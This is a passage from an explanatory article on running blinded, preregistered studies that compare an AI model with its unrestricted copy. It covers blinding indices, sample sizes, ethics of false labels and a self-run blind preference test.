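Suppose 100 people judge the unrestricted model. Sixty guess correctly, 25 guess wrongly and 15 are unsure. The index is (60 − 25) ÷ 100, or 0.35. It would be 1 if everyone guessed correctly, 0 if right and wrong guesses balanced, and −1 if everyone guessed wrongly. With 100 people, the margin of error is about 0.17 either way, which gives a range of about 0.18 to 0.52.

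Researchers disagree about what index value is too high. *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?* counts 0.2 or more as unblinded, while *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended triple-network*, a trial of chiropractic treatment, accepts values up to 0.30, so a result of 0.35 fails both standards.

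But an index for one model can mislead when read alone. In *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024) point out that most people may guess the same thing whatever they received. In one acupuncture trial, 33 of 44 patients who had real acupuncture thought it was real, and so did 36 of 45 who had a sham version. Bang's index was 0.50 for the real treatment and −0.60 for the sham, though the patients couldn't tell which they had.

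Petroff and colleagues propose subtracting one group's guesses from the other's. In that trial, 75% of the real group and 80% of the sham group guessed "real", a difference of only five percentage points. The table applies both measures to AI models. The guesses about the unrestricted model are the same as before, and the last two columns give two possible sets of guesses about the standard model:

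| Guess | Unrestricted model | Standard model, if raters can tell | Standard model, if they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unrestricted" | 60 | 25 | 60 |
| "Standard" | 25 | 60 | 25 |
| Unsure | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Bang's index | 0.35 | 0.35 | −0.35 |

An index of 0.35 for the unrestricted model can occur with either poor or perfect blinding. If we divide the unsure answers equally, as Petroff and colleagues suggest, 67.5% of raters call this model "unrestricted". The share who say the same about the standard model is 32.5% if raters can tell the models apart, a difference of 0.35, and 67.5% if they can't, a difference of zero.

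Petroff and colleagues would rather not offer an "unsure" option. At two hospitals in the same heart trial, 29% and 72% of patients chose it, probably because staff asked the question differently. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes of Imperfectly Blinded Controlled Clinical Trials* notes that people may also choose it to seem balanced, even when they have a hunch. Researchers could require a guess and then ask how confident the person is.

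### What a correct guess means

Raters may identify the unrestricted model correctly even when the blinding worked. If they expect it to write better stories, they may recognise it only because its stories are better, just as some microdosers may have guessed correctly because they felt better.

*Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials* (Webster, Bishop and colleagues, 2021) contrasts two patients in a drug trial who both decide that their pill is a real antidepressant. This guess threatens the trial when a patient makes it because of a dry mouth and then feels better, but not when a patient makes it because they already feel better.

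A trial of vitamin C for colds seems to have had the first kind of problem. The vitamin tasted sour and the placebo sweet, so some participants worked out which they had. Vitamin C appeared to help overall, but not among participants who remained blinded. In a stroke trial, by contrast, doctors expected the drug sulfinpyrazone to beat aspirin, so they guessed that patients who did well had taken it. Aspirin turned out to be more effective.

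Because of this ambiguity, CONSORT's *20b. How blinding was achieved*, part of a widely used standard for reporting medical trials, does not require researchers to test blinding, but asks those who do to report the full results. Webster and colleagues think the tests are still worth doing if researchers also ask people the reasons for their guesses. That seems right for AI models, because a rater who says "it used three emojis" is giving a very different reason from one who says "it was better", even if raters may not know their true reasons. In the study by Krichevsky and colleagues, the evaluators preferred the physicians' answer 207 times out of 210. They could have identified ChatGPT by its long answers or by its mistakes, but nobody asked them which they had used.

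The two-by-two design also helps check whether raters' guesses could explain the unrestricted model's lead, because it measures how much believing a model is unrestricted raises its ratings. In the worked example, that belief adds 0.6 points. If raters in the unlabelled arm call the unrestricted model "unrestricted" 35 percentage points more often than the standard one, their guesses could add about 0.35 × 0.6, or 0.21 points, to its lead, which is more than the whole model effect of 0.1. This estimate is likely to be too high, because a private guess probably influences people less than a clear label does.

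This problem affects the labelled groups less, as long as participants believe the label. Researchers should therefore ask participants in these groups, after the last rating, whether anything made them doubt the label. If the model effect appears only in the unlabelled group, unblinding is a likely cause.

### How many people the study needs

A study has 80% power if it would detect a real effect of a given size four times out of five. For a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly:

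n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false alarms and 0.84 from the 80% power. A difference of 0.2 standard deviations requires about 390 people per group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter limit of 0.5% for new claims, which raises the numbers:

| Effect to detect | Needed with a 5% limit | Needed with a 0.5% limit |
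|---|---|---|
| One model wins 60% of votes | 190 votes | 330 votes |
| One model wins 55% of votes | 780 votes | 1,330 votes |
| Ratings differ by 0.2 standard deviations | 390 people per group | 670 people per group |
| Ratings differ by 0.1 standard deviations | 1,570 people per group | 2,660 people per group |

With the 5% limit, a reasonable plan would assign 390 people to each of the two labels and 390 to no label, for a total of 1,170. Half of each group would use each model. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the label effect in the worked example would be 0.6, give or take 0.14. The model effect, which compares 585 people with 585, would be 0.1, give or take 0.11.

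That range includes zero, but the study would have shown only that the unrestricted model is unlikely to be more than about 0.2 points better, not that the models are equally good. To make such a result useful, researchers should decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter.

Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many people as detecting a label or model effect of the same size, because an interaction is a difference between two differences and combines the errors in all four group averages. For an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, that means about 3,100 people across the four labelled groups instead of 780. A smaller study could easily miss an interaction of that size, so finding none would not show that the label and model effects simply add together.

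The vote totals hold only if every vote comes from a different person. Ten votes from one rater contain less information than ten from different raters, because a person who likes blunt replies will like them repeatedly. If each rater casts m votes, and one person's votes have a correlation of ρ, researchers should multiply the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten votes each and a correlation of 0.1, the total rises from 780 votes to about 1,480, from 148 people.

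Researchers also need to account for differences among raters in the analysis. Guo and colleagues had 864 ratings from only six clinicians. Their statistical model accounted for some clinicians being stricter and some cases being harder, but not for clinicians differing in how much they favoured the AI's answers. The uncertainty about what other clinicians would think is therefore probably larger than the reported margin of error. Researchers need to account for differences among prompts too, because even 1,000 people judging the same five prompts provide little evidence about how the models would compare on other prompts.

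Sometimes fewer raters are enough. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a large comparison of computer-generated speech in Indian languages, found that the ranking of five to seven systems became stable with 100 to 200 raters. But a ranking can be stable because most of the systems are far apart. A standard model and its abliterated copy may be very close, so comparing them may take more raters.

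### Publishing the plan and telling participants the truth

Researchers running a study like this could compare the models on creativity, honesty or warmth, with either list of prompts, and in single replies or conversations, then report whichever comparison came out best. Preregistration prevents this. Before collecting any data, researchers publish the prompts, the sample size, the rules for excluding participants and one main outcome, such as the overall rating on prompts that both models answer. They can still explore other comparisons, but readers will know which ones they planned.

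Exclusion rules matter more now that AI agents can fill in online surveys. Morabito and colleagues put an invisible button on each page that automated software could still press. They also reviewed every submission by hand without knowing which description the participant had seen, and replaced ten participants before analysing any outcomes.

The false labels are a form of deception, so an ethics board should approve the study first. Researchers can state in the consent form that participants will learn some details only at the end. Afterwards, researchers should reveal which model each person used, explain why the label was false, and let people withdraw their data. This is especially important if participants discussed their health or a personal crisis, because some may have trusted advice because of the false label.

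Researchers who don't want to lie to participants can leave out the false labels and use four groups, with each model shown under its true label and under no label. In the worked example, the gap between the models would be 0.7 points with true labels and 0.1 without, so labels would account for the other 0.6. This design can't measure how the "unrestricted" label affects ratings of a standard model, and it depends more heavily on good blinding in the unlabelled groups.

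### A test one person can run

A single user can't learn what people in general prefer, but can find out whether their own preference survives without the names. The microdosers who hid their capsules in coded envelopes did something similar. The user needs both models and either a friend or a short computer script:

1. Write down a prediction, such as "I will prefer the unrestricted model at least three times out of four."
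2. Draw about 50 prompts at random from past conversations, without choosing favourites.
3. Have the friend or script send each prompt to both models in a new conversation with the same settings, and save the replies unseen.
4. Have the friend or script set aside any prompt that either model refuses, and keep 40 of the rest.
5. Have the friend or script toss a coin for each prompt to decide which reply becomes A and which becomes B, and store the key in a separate file.
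6. Read each pair, choose a favourite, then guess which reply came from the unrestricted model and note why.
7. Open the key only after judging all 40 pairs.

Someone with no preference would choose the same model in 27 or more of 40 pairs only about 4% of the time, so 27 is a sensible threshold. Someone who prefers one model in three out of four pairs would reach it about 90% of the time. With only 20 pairs, the threshold is 15 and the same person would reach it only about 62% of the time, which makes a score below the threshold hard to interpret.

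The guesses are a small discrimination test with the same threshold. Suppose a user predicted a clear win for the unrestricted model, but chose it 21 times and guessed correctly 19 times. They have good reason to think that much of its appeal on ordinary prompts came from its name. If they chose it 30 times and also guessed correctly 30 times, they may be able to tell from their notes whether they preferred the replies or recognised the model.

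For long conversations, the user can compare whole days. The friend sets the chat program to always display the name "Model X" and tosses a coin for each pair of days to decide which model runs first. Each night before going to bed, the user rates that day's conversations and records any refusals. After ten pairs, one model must have the higher rating in at least nine for chance to be an unlikely explanation.
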